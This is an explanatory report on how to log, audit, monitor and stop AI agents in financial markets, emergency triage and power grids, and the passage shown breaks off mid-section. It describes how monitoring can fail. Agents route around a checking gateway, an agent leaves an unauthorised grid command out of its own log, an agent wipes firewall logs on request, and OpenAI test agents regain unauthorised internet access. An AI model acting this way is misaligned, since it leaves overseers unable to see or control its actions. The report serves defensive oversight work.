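# The infrastructure needed to monitor AI agents in power grids, healthcare triage and financial markets

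## What do AI agents do in these three sectors, and what does it mean to monitor them?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions towards a goal, without a person approving each step. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They act through tools, which are functions that let the model read a database, run a simulation, send a message or place an order. Companies in finance, healthcare and electricity supply have begun to use agents, mostly to prepare work for people but sometimes to act directly. All three sectors already monitor their operations closely, but engineers and regulators designed that monitoring for human staff and for programs that follow rules written in advance. Monitoring an agent involves recording what it does, watching it while it runs, being able to stop it, and finding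 out afterwards what went wrong.

### What counts as an agent

The legal scholar Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, compares a language model to a copilot, which produces content on request, and an agent to an autopilot, which pursues a goal on the user's behalf. Actual products blur that line. Haufe's *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten*, an article on German grid operation, offers a more useful test, which is whether the system can write data or only read it. The article's example is a control-room product that is called an "agent" but can only read data, which makes it an assistant in practice.

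*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) separates two properties that the access test treats as one. An agent's tools determine what it can change in the world. Its autonomy, or how far it proceeds without asking, depends on how somebody has configured it. A coding agent, for example, can stop for permission at every step or work through a long task from one prompt. The same triage software could therefore advise nurses in one hospital and set priorities by itself in another, so anyone monitoring it has to know its permissions and settings as well as its model.

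Older automation in the three sectors can look like an agent from outside. A typical trading algorithm splits a large order into small pieces so that other traders do not notice it. It may be fast and tuned with machine learning, but its designers decided beforehand which data it reads and which orders it can send. Algorithms of this general kind accounted for half of the cash-market turnover on India's National Stock Exchange in the 2025 financial year, according to Republic World's *Agentic AI Now Runs Research*. By contrast, an agent could read a news report, conclude that the current strategy no longer fits, write another and trade on it.

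A risk score is simpler still, since it only turns a set of inputs into a number. HealthDay's *Protocol IDs Patients Who Can Be Treated While Seated in the ED* (2026) describes a Harvard-led team's model that predicts whether each patient arriving at an emergency department needs a bed. A partner hospital that adopted the resulting protocol shortened the average stay by 11 minutes. Unlike this model, a triage agent questions patients and chooses each question based on the last answer. Two patients with the same illness may therefore have quite different conversations, and a reviewer has to check the conversation as well as the result.

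Conventional grid controllers respond to measurements according to fixed rules. A voltage regulator, for instance, changes the setting (the "tap") on a transformer when the voltage leaves a set band, and engineers can test that rule across its whole range. Schäfer and Kummerow, of the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, built an agent that relieves overloaded lines by rerouting power through switches or adjusting transformer taps. In first experiments with simulated grids, it solved the problems consistently, which is encouraging but covers only the scenarios they tried.

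### Three example agents

It helps to have one concrete agent in mind for each sector. The three that follow are illustrations and describe no real product.

The trading agent works for a market maker, a firm that continually offers both to buy and to sell a security and earns the gap between the two prices. A fast conventional program posts the offers, and the agent adjusts that program's strategy. It reads prices, news and the firm's current holdings, then changes the width of the gap, the size of the offers and the limit on the firm's position.

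The triage agent questions patients by tablet or phone as they arrive at an emergency department. It looks up their medical records and assigns each patient one of five urgency levels, which decides their place in the queue. Its most dangerous error is under-triage, giving a patient a lower urgency level than their condition warrants.

The grid agent follows measurements and alarms from a regional power network. When a line is heading for overload, the agent simulates remedies such as opening a switch or asking a power station to produce less. In its advisory version, an operator must approve each change before it takes effect, an arrangement called a human in the loop. In its acting version, the agent sends commands straight to the operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that control physical equipment.

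### Four functions that are easy to confuse

Suppose the trading agent misreads a headline about a takeover and raises the firm's position limit tenfold.

Logging stores a time-stamped record of the headline, the model's output, the command that changed the limit and the orders that followed. Entries linked from the first instruction to the last action form a trace, but even a perfect trace does not slow the orders down.

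In live monitoring, a person or program, called the monitor, examines the agent's behaviour as it runs. Here the monitor might compare the new limit with the usual range and raise an alert. The alert changes something only if it leads to an intervention. Another program might block the new limit, or a trader might use the kill switch, which stops the agent at once and cancels its pending orders. The firm then needs a fallback, a way of working without the agent, such as running the conventional program on cautious fixed settings.

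Investigation comes later, to find the cause. The headline may have been false, the model may have misunderstood it, or somebody may have planted an instruction in the text. The cause matters to other firms too, because other agents built on the same model may make the same mistake.

An operator that buys one of these functions does not automatically get the others. An alert is of little use if the person who receives it has no authority to stop the agent. A kill switch without a fallback can also cause harm. Patients keep arriving after the triage agent stops, and a grid agent that halts halfway through a series of switching steps may leave the network weaker than before. Human approval is less effective when the approver has too little time or information to assess the agent's proposed action.

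A language model cannot reliably distinguish a document's content from instructions hidden in it, so a rule set only in its prompt may fail. Haufe recommends enforcing limits in the surrounding software, through narrow write permissions, a fixed stopping point and a log. It also recommends naming a person who can step in.

Kolt is more doubtful about monitoring in general. Monitoring is a standard remedy in economics when one party delegates work to another who knows more, but Kolt argues that it may not work on agents that operate at great speed and scale and whose decisions nobody can interpret. This is a strong objection to having people follow an agent's reasoning as it happens. It is a weaker objection to a hard limit on position size, which works even if nobody understands why the agent tried to exceed it. Investigation is harder to defend against the objection. In the post *Emerging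 Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, an executive of FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, lists multi-step reasoning among the risks of agents because it can make outcomes difficult to trace or explain.

### How far deployment has gone

Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, made the broadest measurement of the shift from reading to acting by studying tools published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside systems. Stein gathered 73,338 possible tool packages, called servers, from the code-sharing site GitHub and a public registry, and filtered them down to 19,388 that held 177,436 distinct tools. A language model sorted the tools into three groups: perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. As a check, fourteen experts each labelled 100 tools and agreed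 with the model 81% of the time.

Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of tool downloads, a proxy for use. Only 36% of the tools published over the whole period were action tools, so the growth reflects what developers chose to install more than what was available. Much of the growth came from tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer.

Downloads are a weak proxy for use because they don't show whether an agent ever called the tools in a package. Stein also had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers. The data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out, and they exclude the private tools that a bank or grid operator would build for itself.

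Software and IT work accounted for 67% of the tools in Stein's study and about 90% of server downloads. Healthcare and industrial tasks fell into a residual group with roughly 5% of the tools and 1% of the downloads. The medical tools tended to support lesser tasks, such as processing images, rather than authorising prescriptions. In finance, by contrast, the number of servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The study is therefore good evidence that agents in general are moving from reading to acting, and some evidence that this is happening in finance, but it offers very little on hospitals or power grids.

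**Financial markets.** Agents already trade without a person approving each order, and the clearest cases are among private investors. The brokerage Moomoo opened its platform to trading agents in April 2026. Its US chief executive expects them to carry out about 20% of its trading volume by the end of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds*, though Moomoo has a commercial interest in promoting the product. The same article describes a 19-year-old investor whose agent scans options trades for signs that large institutions are buying, scores what it finds and buys when a trade meets its criteria.

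Large investment firms have mainly used agents for research. Republic World describes a system at the hedge fund Man Group that proposes trading ideas, writes the code to test them and evaluates the results, while people still make the decisions about capital. But Ruppert lists agents that execute trades among the types that US brokers are beginning to explore, and says agents in general are in "early practical deployment". St. Clair (2026) reported in November, in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, that professional traders consider agentic traders "a long way off" and cite the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. The example market-making agent is thus some way ahead of what large firms have described in public, but amateurs can already buy agents with its basic ability to trade unaided.

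**Healthcare triage.** Most of the documented systems give advice or sort a queue. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study in which nurses with an AI tool were better at spotting patients who needed critical care. The US company TriageLogic (2026) sells software that collects patients' descriptions of their symptoms and flags urgent cases for staff, who decide what to do. SimonMed, a US chain of imaging centres, runs software on live CT scans that brings suspected emergencies to a radiologist's attention sooner. This software does triage, but it is not an agent in the sense used here because it detects a set list of findings and does not plan a series of steps.

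None of these products both questions a patient and sets the urgency level on its own. AI may do more elsewhere. RAND Europe's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS* reports that parts of Britain's health service use AI in triage, but that little is known about how. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviewed 27 studies and found promising predictions but no proof of better outcomes for patients.

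**Power grids.** Agents are used daily around the grid for tasks other than controlling it. California's grid operator runs several in production to review requests to take power stations and lines out of service. Each night they analyse more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes, and human reviewers make the final decisions. This account comes from *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* by Khuhro, an executive at the company that built the system. At the US utility Duke Energy, agents prepare data for studies of new grid connections and engineers make the decisions, according to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*. EPRI, the industry's research institute, has built similar tools. Its *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) presents one that answers plain-language questions about alarms and another that directs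 a group of agents to run planning studies.

VDE dialog's *Grid operations* (2026) describes GridCompanion, a German control-room assistant now in its first real-world tests. It has read-only access, and operators remain responsible for every decision. Office software can have more autonomy. Haufe describes a pilot at a German distribution company in which the software requests missing documents by itself and writes what it extracts into the planning data. A wrong entry there can also do damage, but somebody has time to find it. The closest documented match for the version of the example grid agent that takes actions is in simulations by Schäfer and Kummerow.

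Public reports probably understate how much AI is in use. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* describes limited visibility into where operators have deployed AI and how much they depend on it.

### How the sectors differ

Haufe suggests deciding how much independence a system should have by asking what a step can change, how often it runs, whether someone can undo it before damage occurs, and whether people can check the result. The table applies much the same questions to the three example agents and adds who would be harmed by an error. The times are order-of-magnitude estimates.

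| Example agent | Time in which harm develops | Can the action be reversed? | How soon is the right answer known? | Who is harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Seconds to minutes | Pending orders, yes; completed trades, rarely | Losses show within seconds; whether the strategy was sound may take weeks | The firm first, then other traders and investors |
| Triage | Minutes to hours | The urgency level, yes; lost treatment time, no | Hours to days, sometimes never | The patient |
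| Grid | Under a second to tens of minutes | A switch, often within minutes; a blackout may take hours to repair | Physical effects show within seconds; whether another remedy was better needs simulation | Homes, businesses and hospitals across an area, and crews working on the lines |

Of the three sectors, trading gives the quickest feedback, because a monitor can read the firm's losses directly. Those losses can grow just as quickly, so the agent's shutoff has to be automatic.

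In triage, a nurse usually has time to correct a wrong urgency level, but it is hard to know that the level is wrong. On a screen, a patient who is getting worse in the waiting room looks the same as one who can safely wait. A monitor that only watches the agent will miss the decline. Somebody has to check the patient again, for example by measuring pulse and blood pressure.

On the grid, a bad switching command can trigger automatic protection equipment before anyone reacts, and the effects may spread to other lines. Much of the checking therefore has to happen before the command is sent. A simulator can do part of it if its model matches the current network, including any line a repair crew has just taken out of service.

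## What must be recorded about an agent's actions, and how can the record be trusted?

If investigators have the program and data behind a past decision by a conventional trading algorithm or voltage regulator, they can rerun the program and get the same result. This often fails with an agent built on a language model, because the model's output is partly random and the context and live data may have changed. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that six security agencies from five countries issued in May 2026, warns that agents may act differently on prompts that appear identical. An operator therefore has to store what the agent saw and did at the time.

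### The minimum record

Nine fields cover most of what an investigator would need.

| Field | What it contains | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | A unique credential that leads to the agent and to whoever it acts for | Two agents that share an account look like one |
| Model and prompt version | The exact model that answered, and the version of its standing instructions | Nobody can tell whether an update changed the agent's behaviour |
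| Delegated authority | Who authorised the agent, for which tasks and within what limits | Anything the agent was technically able to do looks legitimate |
| Inputs seen | The messages, documents and measurements that reached the model | Poor judgement looks the same as good judgement on bad data |
| Tool calls and results | Each tool, its exact arguments and its response, including errors | A failed lookup looks like an empty file |
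| Sub-agents started | Each sub-agent's identifier, its task and the agent that started it | Part of the work disappears from the trace |
| Action taken | The command as sent, and whether the receiving system accepted it | An attempted action looks like a completed one |
| Approvals | Who approved which exact action, or which rule made approval unnecessary | A blank may mean that nobody approved the action or that nobody recorded the approval |
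| Time | When each step began and ended, and on which clock | Nobody can establish the order of events |

Logs for human staff and fixed algorithms already contain some of this, such as the user account, the command and the time, but the fields for prompts, tool results and sub-agents are new. Recording delegated authority also takes more care, because a nurse's authority follows from a job and a licence, whereas an agent has only the authority that somebody gave it, possibly for a single task.

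### A trace from the triage agent

Suppose a 58-year-old man with a tight chest checks in with the example triage agent. Every entry below belongs to trace T-4471 and also includes the agent identifier (triage-07), the exact model version, the prompt version (12) and the agent's authority. A standing order from the head of the department lets the agent read medical records and set urgency levels 1 to 3 by itself (level 1 is the most urgent of five).

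| No. | Time | Follows from | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:10 | Check-in | Session opens on tablet 3 |
| 2 | 14:02:41 | 1 | Input: patient types "tight chest since lunch, probably indigestion" |
| 3 | 14:02:44 | 1 | Tool call: medical records, patient 20815, medication list. Result at 14:02:49: error 504, no response in time |
| 4 | 14:02:50 | 1 | Sub-agent triage-07-b starts. Task: summarise heart risk from medication. Input: empty list. Output: "no heart medication" |
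| 5 | 14:03:30 | 1 | Action: urgency level 3; queue system accepts it. Approval: unnecessary for level 3 under the standing order |
| 6 | 14:19:05 | 5 | Nurse 112 measures pulse and blood pressure and changes the level to 2 |

Without the trace, the hospital would know only that the agent assigned level 3 to a patient who needed level 2, which looks like poor medical judgement. Entries 3 and 4 suggest another cause. The records system did not respond, and the sub-agent received an empty list and reported the missing information as a favourable finding. The hospital can now correct how the software handles failed lookups and search for other patients who arrived during the same outage. The trace also shows that the delay lasted 15 minutes and 35 seconds.

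The case depends on details that look unimportant at the time. A log of only the agent's actions would include entry 5 but not the failed lookup.

### From a proposal to working tools

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) set out an early scheme for this kind of record. It assessed three measures that would show where, why, how and by whom agents are used. The first is an agent identifier, which lets other parties know that they are dealing with an agent and possibly which one. It can come with an "agent card" that lists the underlying model, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and organisations responsible for it. A bank could then refuse requests from agents whose cards lack evidence of adequate security.

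The other two measures are real-time monitoring and activity logs, as in the earlier example of the misread headline. Monitoring alone does not require anyone to keep the data, which matters to customers with confidential information. The measures also support each other. For example, one agent that moves money quickly may be harmless, but thousands doing the same could overload a market, and monitoring requires identifiers to connect them.

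Chan and colleagues offered these as options for study and did not call for their immediate introduction. They also noted that no method existed for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. The hospital's trace contains triage-07-b only because the hospital's own software started it. If an agent can start a copy of itself through an outside service, the deployer's log may show only an ordinary web request.

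Engineers have since built tools that collect such logs automatically. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, describe a package that wraps each public function in an agent's Python code. When the agent calls a function, the wrapper writes a "start" entry, followed by a "complete" or "error" entry with the duration. The package sorts entries into three groups:

- **Operational** entries cover the agent's function calls, with their arguments and results.
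- **Cognitive** entries cover the prompts sent to the model, its responses and any reasoning it writes out.
- **Contextual** entries cover contact with outside systems, such as web requests, database queries and files.

All three carry a trace number and a span number. A span is one operation with a beginning and an end. *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that each span records what the agent did, when it happened and which earlier operation led to it. In the triage trace, the "Follows from" column identifies that earlier operation. It shows that one step started another, but not why the model chose that step.

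*AgentTrace* presents a design and reports no measurements of how much the package captures. In this design, the agent keeps running if logging fails. That is sensible for a developer looking for bugs, but a grid operator may prefer to hold each switching command until it has been logged. A full disk could then stop the agent, so the operator would need a fallback.

*AgentTrace* can export its entries to OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing software. The software vendor Greptime (2026) explains that conventional tracing had categories for web requests and database queries but none for invoking an agent. OpenTelemetry's newer *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* fill that gap with standard names for an agent's identifier, version and conversation. They also have separate fields for the model that the software requested and the model that responded. In the documentation's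 example, the software requests "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" responds. If the provider later assigns the name "gpt-4" to a different version, only the second field will show the change.

However, the default settings leave out much of the evidence. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, tracing software should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the developer opts in, because they are often sensitive and large. Tool arguments and results are also optional. A hospital that kept the defaults would see that its agent called the records tool and got an error, but it would not see the patient's answer or the sub-agent's empty input. For live systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, under its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the trace.

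The standard fields for agents and tool calls also don't cover delegated authority or human approval, so deployers have to add their own. The standard field names may still change because, according to the vendor TrueFoundry, the conventions were still marked "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August 2026.

Work on identity is at a similar stage. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies existing login and permission standards to agents. By September 2026, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, had adopted the draft. An early version, IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), required every agent to have a unique identifier that stays the same for as long as the agent's identity exists, because audit records depend on it. According to the website API Evangelist, the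 draft also requires tamper-evident audit records that contain the agent's identifier, the party it acts for, the resource it used, the decision on its request and a correlation number that links entries in different systems.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, found that the draft's minimum fields include the action that the agent requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. A trading agent's log could meet that minimum by showing that the agent changed its position limit, without showing that it raised the limit tenfold. According to a separate IETF draft on audit architecture, existing logs often capture isolated events but do not consistently show who delegated what, or how permissions changed along the way.

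### Detecting changes with a hash chain

An accurate trace is of little use if someone can rewrite it unnoticed. A hospital might want to hide a case of under-triage, or an intruder a break-in. A tamper-evident log lets others detect such changes, though it does not prevent them.

The usual method relies on a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short code, the hash. Changing even one character produces a different hash, and a good function makes it impractical to find a second text with the same one. In a hash chain, the function combines each new entry with the hash before it:

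h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the hash of the current entry and h(i−1) is the hash of the previous one. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry.

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit output. The example here uses a simpler function that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the new entry and keeps the last two digits. It starts from h(0) = 10 and uses three numbers from the triage trace: the error code 504, the agent's urgency level 3 and the nurse's corrected level 2.

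| Entry | Original calculation | Original hash | Calculation after forgery | Forged hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lookup fails, error 504 | 7 × 10 + 504 = 574 | 74 | Unchanged | 74 |
| 2. Agent sets level 3 (forged: level 2) | 7 × 74 + 3 = 521 | 21 | 7 × 74 + 2 = 520 | 20 |
| 3. Nurse sets level 2 | 7 × 21 + 2 = 149 | 49 | 7 × 20 + 2 = 142 | 42 |

Suppose somebody changes entry 2 so that the agent appears to have chosen level 2 from the start. If the forger changes only the entry, an auditor who recalculates the hashes will get 20 where the log contains 21 and detect the change. A more careful forger also replaces the hashes of entries 2 and 3. The log is then consistent, and an auditor who has only the log can't tell that it was changed.

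Someone outside the hospital can detect the forgery if they already hold the original latest hash, 49, because the forged log ends in 42. The operator must therefore deposit the latest hash with someone else. That one number protects all the entries before it without disclosing the patient's details. The operator has to repeat the deposit regularly, because anything written after the last one can still be rewritten. A deposit once an hour may be enough for a triage agent, but a trading agent can send a great many orders in an hour and may need more frequent deposits.

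Kodathala's *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls and keeps a hash-chained log of the gateway's decisions on a separate machine. The paper acknowledges the same limit, which is that an administrator who rewrites the whole database can escape detection unless someone else holds the latest hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues more generally that if an operator keeps a log within its own systems, others must still trust the operator. It proposes recording hashes on a blockchain, but accepts that a time-stamping service or a public log may offer similar protection. For a hospital or a power company, it would be simpler to have an auditor or regulator store the latest hash every hour.

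None of this cryptography is new. *NovaFabric* (2026), which seals the records of complete agent sessions, traces the linked hashes to work by Haber and Stornetta on time-stamping documents. Crosby and Wallach later arranged the hashes in a tree, so an auditor can check one entry among a million with about 20 hashes instead of recalculating the whole chain. Certificate Transparency, a public record of the certificates that identify websites, uses such trees across the internet.

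Kodathala's gateway can delete personal data without breaking the chain. It encrypts sensitive content and, on a valid request, erases that content but keeps the row. An auditor can still verify the chain, but an investigator can no longer see the erased details.

### Actions that never reach the log

A hash chain protects only entries that have been written to the log. Suppose the grid agent sends three authorised switching commands and logs them, but also sends a fourth, unauthorised command that it doesn't log. The log is identical to the one it would have produced had it sent only the first three, and every hash is valid. No check that reads only this log can therefore establish that every command was authorised. Zhao proves this formally, assuming that the agent and the team running it write their own records and may leave things out.

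Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The sample is small, and an outside log may not catch every error in a more complicated system. The hash chain's failure is less surprising, because a chain secures whatever entries the software supplies, even if they are false or incomplete.

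Auditors can check an agent's log against a second record from a system that the agent does not control. An action that appears only in the second record suggests that the agent's log omitted it or that another user of the same account took it. An action that appears only in the agent's log may have failed or never happened. Much of the equipment for this already exists. Exchanges record the orders they receive, hospital queue systems record changes of urgency, and grid control systems record commands. These records often lack a shared correlation number that ties each action to the agent's trace.

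The second record is complete only if every action has to pass through the system that writes it. Kodathala tested two agent runtimes (the software that runs the model and its tools) with their built-in tools left on alongside the gateway. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action and never consulted the gateway, so the gateway's log would have been intact but missing that action. Deployers first have to close such routes around the gateway. The gateway's speed is less of a concern. In Kodathala's separate test with 15 language models, deciding on a call added at most 0.03 milliseconds.

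Approvals need independent evidence as well. Zhao constructs a case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the firm's authorisation server recorded a person's approval of that exact recipient and attachment, and the mail gateway recorded a matching delivery. For a second, the agent's chat window recorded a click on "confirm", but the server held no approval. The second email disproves the firm's claim, provided the server's log is complete. To prove the claim, an auditor would have to match every delivered email to an approval. For a third email, the server's log was lost, and Zhao treats the result as undecidable because a person may still have approved the email.

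An operator's approval of an advisory grid agent's proposal should name the switch and the operation, and a system outside the agent should store it. Approval to "relieve the overload" would cover almost anything the agent did next. Even a precise approval proves only that someone using the operator's account gave it, not how well that person understood the proposal.

### What the six agencies recommend

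The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys or certificate. Operators should keep a registry of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and deny access to any that aren't listed. One reason is that if several agents share a key and an intruder steals it, the log will attribute the intruder's actions to a trusted agent, in entries that look normal and pass the hash chain check.

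The agencies also recommend unified audit logs for all exchanges between agents. In their example, separate agents plan a payment, look up the details and carry it out, and the payment goes wrong. Each agent's log records only part of what happened, so investigators struggle to find the step that caused the error.

The agencies advise isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs. In one of their scenarios, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software updates. A malicious employee asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. A separate logging service avoids this by collecting entries from the surrounding software and accepting additions but no edits. The agencies also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. It also makes sense for someone outside the team that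 runs the agent to control the logging service, since that team may have its own reasons to change an entry.

The same guidance explains why full logging is difficult. Agents produce long chains of reasoning and take in large amounts of context, so their logs become very large. Much of the content is repetitive or loosely structured, which makes the useful parts hard to find. Some activity may never be logged, because operators cannot always see the sub-agents that an agent starts, and tools may work outside the monitored system. The agencies suggest storage-efficient methods that keep the critical information, but the triage case shows that it is hard to know in advance what is critical. One compromise is to keep everything for a short period and delete what is not needed once the outcome is known, subject to privacy rules and any legal retention period.

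The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This advice would rule out the autonomous versions of all three example agents, even if they kept good logs.

### Why the clocks must agree

The hash chain fixes the order in which entries arrived in a single log, but comparing two logs requires clocks that agree. In Zhao's first email, the server recorded the approval at 10:02:11, the agent recorded the sending at 10:02:14 and the gateway recorded the delivery at 10:02:15. If the server's clock had been five seconds fast, the approval would have been recorded at 10:02:16, and a properly approved email would look like a violation.

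If each clock may be wrong by up to e seconds in either direction, times from two clocks establish an order only when they differ by more than 2e. The four seconds between approval and delivery are conclusive only if both clocks are accurate to within two seconds. A triage agent can easily meet that requirement. On the grid and in trading, the order of events a few thousandths of a second apart may matter. Trading firms already face legal limits on clock error.

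Two techniques reduce the dependence on clocks. Links between spans establish some of the order without them, since a tool cannot return a result before the agent calls it. The second technique is a trusted timestamp, which *NovaFabric* adds to its sealed records. An independent service signs a hash of the record together with the time, which proves that the record existed by then, though the event may have happened earlier.

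### Does recorded reasoning explain a decision?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and *AgentTrace* stores this text where the model's provider makes it available, but does not test whether it is accurate. Recent research has found that written reasoning can be an incomplete guide to what influenced a model's answer. If the triage agent wrote that the patient took no heart medication and so belonged at level 3, other factors may also have influenced its decision.

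Investigators can test the agent's stated reason by replaying the case in a test environment, with the same model and the same inputs, except that the missing medication list is restored. One replay shows little because the result varies from run to run. Suppose the agent chooses level 3 in 41 of 50 runs of the original case, but in only 6 of 50 runs with the list restored. The missing list clearly affected the choice, as the agent's reasoning indicated. If the count had fallen only to 38, the stated reason would have had little influence.

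They should also change details that the reasoning does not mention. The patient guessed that he had indigestion, and the agent may have given that guess too much weight. If removing the words "probably indigestion" moves most runs to level 2, the written reasoning left out an important influence.

To replay a case, investigators need a fuller record than they would for an ordinary audit, including the exact model version, instructions, inputs, tool results and the settings that control randomness. OpenTelemetry has a field for the seed, a number that steers the random choices, but notes that reusing a seed only makes the same result more likely. The hospital also needs continued access to the old model, which it may lose if it rents the model from a provider. A replay measures how the model tends to respond to a case, which is not quite the same as finding what caused a particular answer.

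Kolt's objection that nobody can interpret an agent's decisions therefore applies more to the recorded reasons than to the recorded actions. The hospital can establish that the lookup failed, and fix it, without knowing exactly why the model chose level 3.

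## How quickly must a failure be detected and stopped?

Even a complete log does not limit the damage while an agent is still running. That damage depends on how fast harm builds up and how long the stop takes:

harm before the stop = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act)

Detection lasts from the first harmful action until a monitor raises an alert. A person or program then decides whether to intervene. Action lasts from that decision until the harm stops growing, which may be well after an operator triggers the intervention.

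The table applies the relation to the three example agents, with invented figures.

| | Trading agent | Triage agent | Grid agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Raises its position limit tenfold | Under-triages patients after a faulty update | Opens the wrong switch and overloads a line |
| Rate of harm | $20,000 per second | 2 patients per hour | None for 10 minutes, then the line disconnects |
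| Time to detect | 2 seconds | 6 hours | 5 seconds |
| Time to decide | 45 seconds | 20 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Time to act | 1 second | 10 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Harm before the stop | $960,000 | 13 patients | The line is lost about 2 minutes before the remedy works |

At the trading firm, the human decision takes 45 of the 48 seconds, so a program that decided almost instantly would cut the loss to about $60,000. A perfect detector would save only $40,000. Conventional software poses the same danger as AI agents. In 2012, a faulty program nearly bankrupted the US firm Knight Capital in under an hour.

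In the emergency department, detection takes six of the six and a half hours, because nobody sees a pattern until the nurses compare notes at the end of the shift. If regular re-assessments cut detection to one hour, the agent would under-triage three patients instead of 13. The hospital would still have to find those patients after stopping the agent, because they would still be in the wrong place in the queue.

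On the grid, the remedy is the slowest part of the response. The operator can't close the switch again, because the voltages on its two sides have moved out of step, and has to ask a power station to produce less. The harm also rises abruptly with delay. A response that takes nine minutes causes almost no harm, while one that takes eleven may black out a town. The operator therefore has a deadline, and could meet it by deciding within a minute or by keeping a faster remedy ready, such as a large battery.

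Actual response times can be far longer than any of these. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents regained unauthorised internet access and used it to reach outside systems. A security alert exposed them eleven days after they regained access, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) mentions an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it.

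OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets targets for the company's own research. The monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert is of the highest priority and staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. This second rule is useful outside OpenAI too, because it limits the time to decide and makes stopping the default. But these times are too long for a trading firm, which would lose $72 million in an hour at the rate in the table.

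### Checks in the path and beside it

An in-path check sits between the agent and the system it controls, and every action waits for the result. An out-of-path check examines a copy of the traffic while the action goes ahead.

Only an in-path check can prevent the first harmful action, but it also delays harmless ones. The delay hardly matters for a simple rule, since Kodathala's gateway took only 0.03 milliseconds. Another language model that reads each proposed action might take a second or more. The triage agent could wait that long for each patient. The trading agent could wait that long when it changes the fast program's settings, which it does a few times a minute, but the fast program could not wait that long before each order.

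An out-of-path check has more time, so it can examine a whole trace or compare hundreds of agents, but its alerts come after the agent has acted. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI reviews its staff's use of the coding agent Codex at the end of each turn, when the agent may already have taken several actions. The company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes for long turns.

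An in-path check misses any action that takes another route, as happened with Kodathala's gateway. An out-of-path check can detect such an action if it reads the exchange's or the control system's own records.

Even an in-path check can stop an agent too late if engineers connect it badly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes programs that scan a chatbot's answer as the model writes it and cut it off if it becomes dangerous. During testing, one participant seemed to have defeated the system completely because an implementation error let up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) through after the classifier had flagged the content. A test that only measures whether a monitor raises alerts would miss this kind of fault, so operators also need to test whether the monitor stops the agent in time.

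If an in-path check itself crashes, the surrounding software must either block everything ("fail closed") or let everything through unchecked ("fail open"). Failing closed is usually right for the trading agent, because a few minutes without new orders costs little. It is acceptable for the triage agent only if nurses can take over the queue.

The failure of an out-of-path check is harder to notice, because there are no alerts either when the monitor has failed or when the agent is behaving well. The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a signal that the monitor sends at fixed intervals to show that it is working. If the monitor sends one every five seconds and the agent's software halts after ten seconds without one, the agent can run unmonitored for only about ten seconds. A monitor may keep sending heartbeats after it has stopped receiving data, so operators can also occasionally plant a harmless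 test failure to check that the monitor detects it.

### Fixed limits, anomaly detection and AI monitors

The simplest check compares an action with a fixed limit, such as a maximum position or a list of switches that the agent may operate. It is fast, and anyone can work out afterwards why it blocked an action. But it applies only to the quantity its designers chose. Suppose a rule forbids the trading agent to raise its position limit by more than 50% at a time. Nine successive increases of 30% would each comply, but together they would raise the limit more than tenfold. A cap on the limit itself would prevent this, but the designers would have to anticipate the problem.

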